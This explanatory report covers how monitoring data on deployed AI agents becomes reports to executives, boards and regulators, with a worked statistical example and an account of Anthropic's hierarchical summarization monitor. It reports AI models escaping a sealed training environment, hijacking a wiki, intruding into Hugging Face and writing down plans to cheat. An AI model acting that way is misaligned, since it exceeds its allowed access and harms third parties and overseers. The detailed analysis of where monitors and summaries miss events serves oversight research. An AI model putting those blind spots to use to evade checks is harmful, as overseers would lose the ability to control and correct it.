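# Aggregating Safety Telemetry from AI Deployments into Leadership Reporting

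## How monitoring data becomes a report to leadership

Safety telemetry is the recorded data on what deployed AI systems did. Companies search it for signs of harm or misbehaviour. It includes users' prompts, the models' outputs, the reasoning text that many models write before answering, the models' calls to outside tools, and the access logs of the machines they ran on. Some of it comes from agents, which are AI systems that work through a task over many steps, running commands, editing files and browsing the web. The step-by-step record of an agent's work on one task is called a trajectory, and a long one can fill hundreds of pages.

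The people who can stop, fund or change a deployment (executives, board committees, in some cases ministers) can read only a small fraction of the monitoring data, so they get alerts, briefings and periodic summaries instead. The data goes through several condensation stages before it reaches them. At each stage, a person or program shortens the record and passes on only the shorter version. Large organisations need these stages, but readers further up mostly ask about what they received from the stage below, so it matters a good deal who shortens the record and by what rule.

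### From log entry to human reviewer

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns site names into network addresses, and reached the live internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to seal off. Customers were not using this model, but OpenAI has described the first steps of the response in some detail, and its monitoring also covers employees' use of Codex, its coding agent.

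The event first appeared as a few log entries among a very large number. A monitor, a program that reads telemetry and flags what looks dangerous, processed them first. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's monitors as layered. Activation probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether the case needs human review. In the September case, the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way.

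How much a monitor can report depends on its coverage, the share of activity it reads, and its recall, the share of real problems in that activity that it flags. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI claims coverage of "most internal and external deployment settings", including every internal deployment that uses tools. Recall varies with the model being monitored. OpenAI gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to catch than one that leaves the intention out of its reasoning. To leadership, unread activity and missed problems look the same because neither produces an alert.

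An alert typically contains a category, a severity and a pointer to the trajectory. Triage then determines which alerts a person will examine. At OpenAI, the investigative agents do some of the triage, so software both finds the cases and helps decide which ones people should look at. The responder who opens an alert can still read the trajectory, but she is often the last person in the chain who does, because she passes on only a judgement and a brief written explanation.

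That account then feeds into a written summary or an indicator, which is a number or colour that represents the safety state of a unit or system. A monthly page might show the whole September episode as a "1" in a row for boundary violations. Where leadership oversees many units, staff combine the indicators by a stated rule, such as taking the average or the worst value. This is called a roll-up. The last step is the periodic report, a summary that goes to senior decision-makers at fixed intervals. The sequence below is general, and companies merge or split its rows.

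| Stage | Who acts | What goes on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Logging software | Prompts, outputs, reasoning text, tool calls, access logs |
| Monitor | A program, often a language model | Scores or flags on the part it reads |
| Alert | The monitoring system | A category, a severity, a pointer to the trajectory |
| Triage | Investigative agents or on-call staff | A queue of cases for a person |
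| Human review | Security, safety or research staff | A judgement with a brief account |
| Indicator or written summary | Safety or risk staff | A count, a colour or a paragraph |
| Periodic report | The head of a safety function or an advisory group | A few pages for executives or a board committee |

The middle rows depend heavily on how staff classify events. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, a potential incident can come to light through automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff then follow an internal response plan to decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is, which teams to notify, and whether it meets the criteria for a report to the authorities.

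The label an event gets at this stage can keep it from being reported any further. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki site, and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it, Reuters later found. *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, in The Business Times, gives OpenAI's explanation that the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company then promised to write criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a breach.

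### Escalation and the periodic report

Escalation means reporting a single event upward as soon as it meets a stated condition, without waiting for the next periodic report. OpenAI described its current rules in a technical report on the July 2026 intrusion by its agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's target is for its monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

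That last rule probably matters more than the speed, because without it a busy responder who was in doubt could wait instead of stopping. OpenAI has also built a control that stops a research workload's model output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post. The September event led OpenAI to stop training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the same report. Executives were presumably involved in a halt on that scale, though the on-call responder's three-minute start is better documented.

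Escalation supports immediate decisions about a single event, such as whether to pause a run, isolate a system, notify an affected third party or approve a restart. It works only for events that someone anticipated when writing its trigger conditions. When OpenAI published its technical report, it was still developing severity-based triggers for misalignment (behaviour at odds with a model's instructions, goals or safety limits). The behaviours it listed included attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

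Leaders need the periodic report for slower decisions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead. An executive deciding whether to keep accepting that overhead, or whether to move a threshold, needs rates and trends over time, which individual escalations do not supply. A hundred weak alerts in a quarter may show that a new model behaves worse than the last, even if none of them meets an escalation condition on its own. Urgent decisions still need individual escalations, because a quarterly average does not help someone deciding tonight whether to kill a run.

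On 16 September 2026, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six case reports. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, researchers bring cases to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. Staff then sort each case into one of three tracks. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it needs little further work and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, while complex cases have no fixed timetable.

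Before that, OpenAI's disclosures had been ad hoc. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company conceding that it had often waited until it could collate several instances into one report. OpenAI also cautioned that the six cases do not indicate how often misalignment occurs. Any stream of selected cases has this limit, because it shows readers what can happen without giving them a denominator.

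Very little is public about the periodic reports that AI companies' own leaders read. The closest thing to a public description is a plan in an early beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing the most severe risks. The plan assigned the Preparedness team to write "regular reports" to an internal advisory group, summarizing the latest evidence and recommending changes. It doesn't specify the reports' format, their usual length or how the team would choose its evidence. Outsiders therefore learn about the upper stages of reporting from published risk reports, governance policies and incident investigations. The investigations give a skewed sample because companies write them about reporting chains that failed.

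### Who receives the reports

At OpenAI, the first senior recipient is the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of company leaders. It assesses what frontier models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, and makes recommendations. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The board announced that committee in May 2024, and OpenAI (2025) said it can delay a major model release until safety concerns are resolved. The committee is therefore two steps further from the data than the advisory group, which has the most technical knowledge but can only make recommendations.

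It is less clear how regularly deployment data reaches either body. In its November 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that its risk determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which does not commit it to a schedule. The arrangement is also changing. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. That month, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which was meant to write those regular reports. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

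At Anthropic, reports also go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to go ahead with a model. Before proceeding, they had to share the decision, the capability report behind it and any feedback with the board and the Trust. Anthropic began publishing risk reports later.

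The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework names the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as bodies that might review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

The policies of all three companies are most specific about the point when a model crosses a capability threshold or approaches release. They are much vaguer about the months afterwards, when telemetry accumulates. A board member can learn from them which document must exist before a launch, but much less about what they should receive in an ordinary month.

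### What companies must summarise for governments

The law now also requires some reporting to readers outside the company. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted on 29 September 2025. According to PolicyRisk, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another written schedule. GovBuddy's digest of the bill notes that these submissions are confidential. OpenAI's governance framework, written partly to comply with the Act, describes catastrophic risk in terms of a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The summaries therefore cover a narrow class of risk and are at least two stages removed from the telemetry.

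The Act also requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and faster if it poses an imminent risk of death or injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. The report covers the nature and date of the incident and whether it involved a frontier model. State officials may share it with the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, but the public cannot obtain it through a records request. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information on such incidents, so the government will condense the information further.

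Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a company whose general-purpose model carries systemic risk to report any serious incident to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Under the accompanying Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, a first report is due within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. Signatories must also assign oversight of systemic risk to a committee of the management body or another suitable independent body. OpenAI has assigned it to the board of its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited.

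For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the Model Report, which records its risk assessment under the Code. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. Because releases come quickly, the last exception could postpone many updates.

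The incident duty also has a gap, because it applies only once a company places a model on the market. The main actor in the July intrusion was a research model that OpenAI never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

The newest commitment is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to run internal controls on its models, empower an internal team to check that those controls work, and bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. Each also agreed to designate an independent board committee to "oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the auditors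 (The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). The clause does not specify how often the committee must receive reports or what they must contain. The signatories also did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

The auditors may turn out to be the more important part, because they can examine the material behind the reports. A committee that hears from them can check what its own managers tell it. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and tied the agreements to its commitments under the accord. Depending on the evaluation, assessors get access to monitoring systems, training data and researchers. Apollo is to see flagged behaviours and records of interventions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens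 AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Governments that want more than the summaries have had to ask for it, with mixed results. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of the full set of incidents. The state says subpoenas produced public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications with high-level descriptions. No court has tested these claims. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and has published detailed technical and independent reports.

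## A worked example: one week of 500,000 agent sessions on one page

Serious events are lost at each stage between the logs and the executives, and these losses multiply. This example illustrates the arithmetic with a fictional company and made-up figures. The company's customers run 500,000 agent sessions in a week, and something serious happens in 20 of them, such as an agent copying private files to an outside server. Nobody at the company knows there were 20. At the end of the week, the executives get a single page with a line for confirmed serious events. The example counts only the events that are lost before reaching that page, and ignores any distortion by the people and models who pass the information on.

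### From 20 events to one or two

With 25% coverage (an arbitrary figure, though Anthropic has published real ones for its internal agents), the monitor reads 125,000 sessions, which on average contain 5 of the 20 events. With 80% recall, it flags 4 of those. It also flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions it reads (its false-alarm rate), which adds about 125 false alerts. Staff have time to review 50 of the 129 alerts and pick them at random. They recognise 90% of the true alerts they open. For simplicity, the example assumes they never mistake a harmless session for a real event.

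| Stage | Serious events left | Harmless sessions left | Share of events that pass the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 20 | 499,980 | |
| Sessions the monitor reads | 5 | 124,995 | 25% |
| Alerts | 4 | 125 | 80% |
| Alerts that staff review | 1.55 | 48 | 39% |
| Confirmed events on the page | 1.4 | 0 | 90% |

The chance that any one event reaches the page is the product of the last column, 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.388 × 0.90 = 0.0698, or about 7%.

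Serious events occur in only one in 25,000 sessions, so even a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand produces 31 false alerts for every true one. Real detectors can have much higher false-alarm rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector with a good AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is a standard measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless runs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks, and attacks made up 2% of runs, the detector produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. If the fictional company's monitor flagged 11.8% of harmless sessions, it would produce nearly 15,000 alerts a week, and reviewing 50 of them at random each week would confirm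 a real event about once in 80 weeks.

The 90% for human reviewers may also be too high. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of those, one had caught a real defect that the other had missed.

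Staff time is the tightest constraint in the example. If the company raises coverage from 25% to 100%, the monitor produces 16 true alerts and 500 false ones. The proportion of true alerts doesn't change, so 50 random reviews still confirm 1.4 events on average and the page looks the same. If the company instead keeps coverage at 25% and halves the false-alarm rate, staff can review three quarters of the alerts and confirm about 2.7 events. An executive who saw the count nearly double might well conclude that the agents had become more dangerous, even though the change came from a better monitor. Ranking alerts by severity would help if the ranking is accurate, because staff would use their 50 reviews on the likelier cases.

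### What a zero on the page means

With 20 events in the week, the chance that none appears on the page is (1 − 0.0698)^20, or about 24%. The executives would see one event in 35% of such weeks, two in 25%, and three or more in 16%. They might offer congratulations after a week that shows none and call a meeting after a week that shows three, although 20 events occurred in both.

If an executive sees a zero and asks how many events there might have been, the usual answer is the largest number that would still produce a zero at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − 0.0698)^N = 0.05 gives N ≈ 41, so a zero is compatible, at the 95% level, with about 41 serious events, twice the actual number.

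Medical statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If *n* patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.) Dividing 3 by the 7% chance of detection gives 43, close to the exact answer of 41. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, describes the rule as a regulatory requirement for side effects that did not appear in trials. It also warns that the rule can make an unobserved effect look more frequent than it is. Similarly, the 41 is an upper limit and a poor estimate of the actual number.

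The maximum number of events compatible with a reported zero depends on how thoroughly people looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* uses burglaries to show why the number studied matters. If 99% of a city's residents report that they had no burglaries, burglary is at least rare there, but the same answer from 10% of residents leaves much more room for doubt. If the fictional company had full coverage and its staff reviewed every alert, with recall and reviewer accuracy unchanged, each event would have a 72% chance of reaching the page. A zero would then be compatible with at most 2 events.

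The same arithmetic applies to clean results from before a launch. If testers run 10,000 sessions and see no serious event, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 150 events in a week of 500,000 sessions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues on similar grounds that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in deployment, because people use the models so much.

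All these bounds require a known chance of detection, which is sometimes close to zero. Zhang and colleagues compared the ordering agent's automated quality gate with human review on 100 test conversations. The gate failed none of them, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Since the gate missed all 23, the rule of three puts its recall at 13% at most, and it could be zero.

A language model judged each conversation, and in a set of 220 it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But its scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalization, so 113 of the 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts ended up under brand voice. The gate didn't use those scores anyway, because its developers had connected it only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. This shows that a monitor can detect a problem while the count stays at zero.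 The study covers only one agent, and its test conversations deliberately included many difficult cases, so the rate of 23 defects per 100 should not be expected with ordinary customers.

### What readers need to estimate the total

To get from the page back to the whole week, a reader divides the confirmed count by each event's chance of reaching the page:

estimated events = confirmed events ÷ (coverage × recall × review rate × reviewer accuracy)

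In the example, each confirmed event represents about 14 events, so a page with one confirmed event gives an estimate of 14 and a page with two gives 29. Over many weeks the estimates average 20, but any single estimate is rough, since one confirmed event is compatible with as many as 66 events.

The reader can't estimate the week's total number of events if the page omits any of the factors in the calculation. If it gives recall, the share of alerts reviewed and reviewer accuracy but omits coverage, the reader can work out only that one confirmed event implies about 3.6 events in the sessions the monitor read. The week had about 14 events if the monitor read a quarter of all sessions, and about 72 if it read a twentieth. A page with only "1 confirmed event" is even less useful, because the same line would imply fewer than two events at a company with full coverage and full review.

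Public health agencies do this kind of calculation routinely. For a *Salmonella* infection to enter the US count, the patient has to see a doctor and give a sample, and a laboratory has to test for the bacterium and find it. In *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimated how many infections go uncounted, using surveys of laboratories and a survey that asked people with diarrhoea whether they had sought care and submitted a sample. They concluded that each confirmed *Salmonella* case represents about 39 illnesses, and each confirmed *Campylobacter* case 52.8. After removing infections from travel and from sources other than food, they estimated 1.87 million foodborne *Campylobacter* illnesses a year, with a 90% interval from 696,000 to 3.76 million. This range is wide but far more informative than the 72,218 confirmed cases they started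 from.

The multipliers also depend heavily on severity. For hospitalized *Salmonella* patients, the multiplier is 1.5 instead of 39. The fictional company should expect something similar, because an agent that deletes a database is easier to catch than one that quietly exceeds its permissions. A single multiplier of 14 would then overcount the dramatic events and undercount the quiet ones.

Recall is probably the hardest factor to measure. The company can count the sessions its monitor reads and the alerts its staff open, but to measure recall it needs a set of real events found some other way. Tests give an approximation, but recall can be lower on new data. A second detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* had a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, but it caught 68% on the test set.

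Multiplying by four to account for unread sessions works only if those sessions resemble the ones the monitor read. A company that monitors its riskiest customers first will overestimate the total, and one that skips them will underestimate it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this when it estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Its system picks risky content more often but gives every item some chance of selection. The system records that chance, so analysts can weight each item accordingly and get an unbiased estimate. In three policy areas, this method raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times, which made the estimates more precise for the same labelling budget.

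The company might hope to skip human review and correct the raw alert count instead. Dobi and colleagues give the standard formula for this, the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (alert rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

With 129 alerts in 125,000 sessions, the alert rate is 0.1032%, and the formula gives a true rate of 0.004%, or 20 events in 500,000 sessions. This estimate assumes that the false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1%. If the actual rate were 0.11%, the monitor would produce more alerts and the formula, still using 0.1%, would give 83 events. If it were 0.09%, the formula would give minus 43. When events are this rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can be larger than the event rate itself, so the company needs people to check the alerts.

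### Combining 100 units into one colour

Suppose the fictional company averages safety scores out of 100 from 100 units. Ninety-nine units score 95 and one scores 20. The average is 94.25, and nobody would notice the drop from 95. If the page turns from green to amber below 90, seven units would have to score 20 before the colour changed.

Environmental regulators have argued about this problem for years, because EU law requires them to give each lake, river or stretch of coast a single ecological grade based on many measurements. *Combining Multiple Quality Elements and Defining Spatial Rules for WFD Classification* (Ellis, 2007) records a meeting where British officials compared the options. The table applies those options to the 100 units.

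| Rule | Result with one failing unit in 100 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 94.25, so green | Good units hide bad ones |
| Weighted average | Depends on the failing unit's weight | People have to agree on the weights |
| Share below standard, with 5% allowed | Green | Five failing units can go unnoticed |
| Worst value | Red | Almost always red when there are many units |

The officials thought a simple average suited a body of water that is much the same throughout. Samples from it are repeated measurements of one thing, so averaging them reduces the noise. For measurements that reflect different pressures, such as different kinds of pollution, the officials preferred the worst value, a rule regulators call "one-out, all-out". A coding agent and a customer-service agent can fail for unrelated reasons, so by this reasoning the worst value suits them better than the average.

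The combined indicator has a serious drawback, though. If each of the 100 units independently has a 2% chance of being red in a given week, the chance that none is red is 0.98^100, or 13%, so the indicator is red 87% of the time. It also looks the same whether one unit is red or thirty are. Executives would soon learn to ignore it. Units that share a model or a monitor will tend to turn red together, so the indicator would be red in fewer than 87% of weeks, but more units would be red in those weeks on average.

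Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues note the same complaint about water, where critics consider the one-out, all-out rule unreasonably conservative. The rule also penalises better monitoring, since every extra measurement is another chance to fail. In Poland, officials could grade fish populations in 29% of the waters they assessed between 2010 and 2015, and in nearly half during the next cycle. According to Wodne Sprawy's *How bad is bad water?*, an article in the Polish trade press, the more complete data probably had the biggest influence on the shares of waters rated good and poor.

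Ellis mentions the Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows. To keep the chance of any false red at about 5% across 100 units, the company would have to limit each unit's chance of a false red to 0.05%. A failing unit would then have to get much worse before it turned red. A simpler option, which avoids most of the problem, is to replace the single colour with one line that says "1 of 100 units red" and names the unit.

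### A combined rate that falls while both parts get worse

Totals can mislead even when every figure behind them is correct. Suppose the company runs two fleets of agents, fleet A for routine work and fleet B for riskier work, and knows exactly how many serious events each had in an earlier and a later quarter.

| | Sessions, earlier | Events, earlier | Rate per 10,000 | Sessions, later | Events, later | Rate per 10,000 |
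|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 100,000 | 10 | 1 | 300,000 | 36 | 1.2 |
| Fleet B | 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 100,000 | 110 | 11 |
| Combined | 200,000 | 110 | 5.5 | 400,000 | 146 | 3.65 |

Both fleets got worse, A by 20% and B by 10%, yet the combined rate fell by a third. The combined rate is an average weighted by sessions, and A, which has the lower rate, grew from half of the sessions in the earlier quarter to three quarters in the later one.

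This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A higher share of confirmed patients died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was higher in China.

A reader who has the separate rates can check for a reversal fairly easily. A reversal cannot happen if the mix of groups is the same in both periods, so the reader can apply the earlier mix to the later rates. Here, the earlier half-and-half mix gives a combined later rate of 6.1, up from 5.5, which matches the rise in each fleet. A reversal is also impossible, whatever the mix, if the lowest later rate is above the highest earlier one. The encyclopedia cites simulations in which reversals occur in at most about 3%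 of cases, but it notes that this figure depends on how the researchers generated the data. AI companies have more reason than most to check, because their products often grow at very different speeds.

The combined rate of 3.65 is the right number for an insurer who charges per session and covers both fleets. An engineer who wants to know whether the latest model update made the agents less safe needs the two separate rates and cannot recover them from 3.65.

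### When a shorter record is good enough

The engineer's problem is an instance of a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let X be what the agents did, Y the record that staff have, and Z the page they write. If they compute Z from Y alone, Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. In symbols, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A cleverer analyst or a better model further up the reporting chain can't recover the missing detail without going back to an earlier record or bringing in information from somewhere else.

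When a summary loses no relevant information, the two sides of the inequality are equal, and statisticians call Z a sufficient statistic. Suppose each of the 50 reviewed alerts has the same independent chance of being a confirmed event, and the company wants to know that chance. The order of the confirmed events is irrelevant, so "2 of 50" contains as much information about the chance as the full list does. "2" alone does not, because the reader also needs the 50. If the company instead wants to know whether both events involved the same customer, "2 of 50" is not sufficient.

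Whether a loss of information matters depends on what someone has to decide. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell that makes this precise. Given two sources of information about the same thing, the second is at least as good as the first for every decision exactly when the first can be produced by processing the second or adding noise to it. The theorem assumes that people use each source as well as possible, but an executive with ten minutes can't make good use of 500,000 session logs. A good one-page report may lead her to a better decision even though it contains less information.

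When neither of two sources is a processed version of the other, choosing the more informative one doesn't guarantee a better decision either. Rauh and colleagues give an example with three possible states of the world, in one of which no action earns anything. One signal identifies that state very well and, on average, leaves less uncertainty about the world than the other signal. But a person who relies on it earns 3/8 on average, against 1/2 with the other signal, which better separates the two states where the choice matters. A safety page could have the same fault if it gave precise figures on minor policy violations and very little on the events that might justify a shutdown.

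The zero on the fictional company's page can be enough for some decisions, provided the reader knows about the 7%. An executive who would suspend the agents only after more than 100 serious events in a week can safely leave them running, because a zero makes a total much above 41 unlikely. If her limit were 10, the zero would hardly help, because a week with 11 events would still produce a zero 45% of the time.

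## Anthropic's summaries of summaries for customer use

The fictional company in the worked example reduced each session to a flag and the whole week to a count. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also condenses its customers' activity into prose. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes this method, which Anthropic built to monitor a feature that lets Claude operate a desktop computer. When Anthropic launched the feature in October 2024, it expected some kinds of abuse, such as spam and fraud, and assumed that others would become apparent only once customers used it.

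### Why one score per interaction misses a click farm

Many monitors are classifiers, which read an interaction and return a score for how harmful it looks. A company can combine a user's scores into a figure such as a violation rate. This works if at least some of the interactions are harmful in themselves. Sumers and colleagues describe a case where they may not be, a click farm that defrauds advertising systems with fake clicks. Its operator asks Claude to click a button on a website, which is also what a developer testing the button would ask.

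Suppose a classifier gives every such click a score of 0.02. The developer's 300 clicks then have the same average score as the fraudster's, so no alarm threshold can flag one user without flagging the other. The fraudster's clicks might all land on adverts from unrelated companies, but the scores don't record that. By the data processing inequality, nobody further up the reporting chain can recover it from the scores alone. A sentence or two about each click could preserve it, and someone who read all 300 descriptions would probably notice the pattern.

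Classifiers also tend to find only the kinds of harm they were trained to find. There is far too much unflagged traffic for people to read, and reading it raises privacy concerns.

### From one interaction to a report on one user

An interaction is the full input to Claude and Claude's reply. Its text and images can total hundreds of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In the first stage, a model summarises the interaction in a few hundred tokens with a fixed structure, covering what the user wanted, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used. Anthropic keeps the exact summarisation prompt secret to make it harder for users to attack the summariser.

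The summaries are short enough for a model to read hundreds of them at once. In the second stage, the model combines them into a usage summary, typically about a single user. The usage summary breaks the activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions, so a reviewer can check the model's conclusions against them.

One readable report per user is still too many for staff to review. Anthropic therefore adds definitions of several harm tiers to the prompt, with examples of behaviour for each, and the model assigns a tier that staff use for triage. Like a classifier, the model produces a single label, but it does so after seeing the user's activity as a whole.

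The model is also prompted to flag plainly harmful use that the definitions don't cover. It did so when users tried to buy explosive precursors and components.

Only Anthropic's Safeguards team, which deals with misuse, uses the method. The summaries have the same access restrictions as the original text. Reviewers can respond with warnings or bans, and the patterns they see help Anthropic decide where it needs new classifiers. Apart from known red-teamers (people who misuse the system to test it), the most harmful behaviour the team had found by February 2025 was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces.

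### What the quality check measured

Members of the Safeguards team compared interaction summaries with the original interactions, some from internal red-teaming and some from real customers. They judged whether each summary was accurate (free of invented content) and whether it was complete (included everything important). They answered "Yes", "Mostly" for minor deficiencies, "Partially" for major ones, or "No" for summaries that were misleading or lacked critical information.

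The raters answered "Yes" or "Mostly" for 96% of the summaries when judging whether they were accurate enough to decide if an interaction was harmful, and for 98% when judging whether they were complete enough. The summaries came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), a model from October 2024, so the figures are now a historical baseline. Newer models may summarise the same interactions better, but agents also work for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the 99.9th percentile for uninterrupted work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

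The percentages apply to single summaries, but a usage summary draws on hundreds. At the 2025 rates, a usage summary built from 300 interaction summaries would draw on about 12 that were not accurate enough and 6 that were not complete enough. These errors hardly matter for detecting a click farm, because the other summaries show the same pattern. But if a user has 299 ordinary interactions and one attempt to buy explosives, only one summary can reveal the attempt. The chance that it omits something important would be 2% if omissions were spread evenly, but they are probably more common in long and complicated interactions.

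The second stage can lose information too, and the 96% and 98% figures don't measure this loss. The model has to choose what to include from hundreds of interaction summaries, so it may leave a good one out of the usage summary. Errors from the first stage can also carry over. If the first stage mistakes a fraudster's clicks for software testing, the second may report, without a caveat, that the user tests software.

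Some events never reach either stage. *AgentSpy* (2026), which describes a tool that observes agents from outside their process, notes that trajectories may omit the actions of helper scripts. A summary of such a trajectory could meet the raters' standard for accuracy and completeness and still miss what the script did.

### Why usage summaries were harder to check

A rater can check an interaction summary by reading one interaction, but to check a claim about a user's overall pattern, she might have to read hundreds. The claim also often involves an inference about what the user is trying to do. Anthropic therefore made this checking part of the team's ordinary work. A reviewer first read the usage summary. If she agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, she read the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other interactions.

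The interactions the model cites show whether its evidence supports its conclusion. Because the model picked them, they could be the worst few in an otherwise harmless account. The random interactions help the reviewer judge whether the cited ones are typical. The team then compared the model's harm labels with the reviewers' judgements, using recall and precision (the share of flagged cases that are real), and revised the prompt to improve the results. Sumers and colleagues call the usage summaries "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" but give no percentage.

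This procedure catches false alarms much better than missed harm. If a usage summary left out the harmful activity, the reviewer had no reason to open the originals, and the miss would not count against the model. The measured recall could therefore be too high.

The random sample is also likely to miss rare harm. Suppose a user has 500 interactions, of which 5 are harmful, and the report cites none of those 5. A reviewer who reads 20 at random has about a 19% chance of finding at least one. To estimate how much the summaries miss, Anthropic would need people to read random interactions from users whose reports look clean, which is the kind of reading it wanted to avoid for privacy reasons.

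### Clio looks for patterns across many users

Some abuse is spread over so many accounts that a report on any one of them would look harmless. Anthropic has a second system for this, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described two months before the post on hierarchical summarization. Clio works in five steps:

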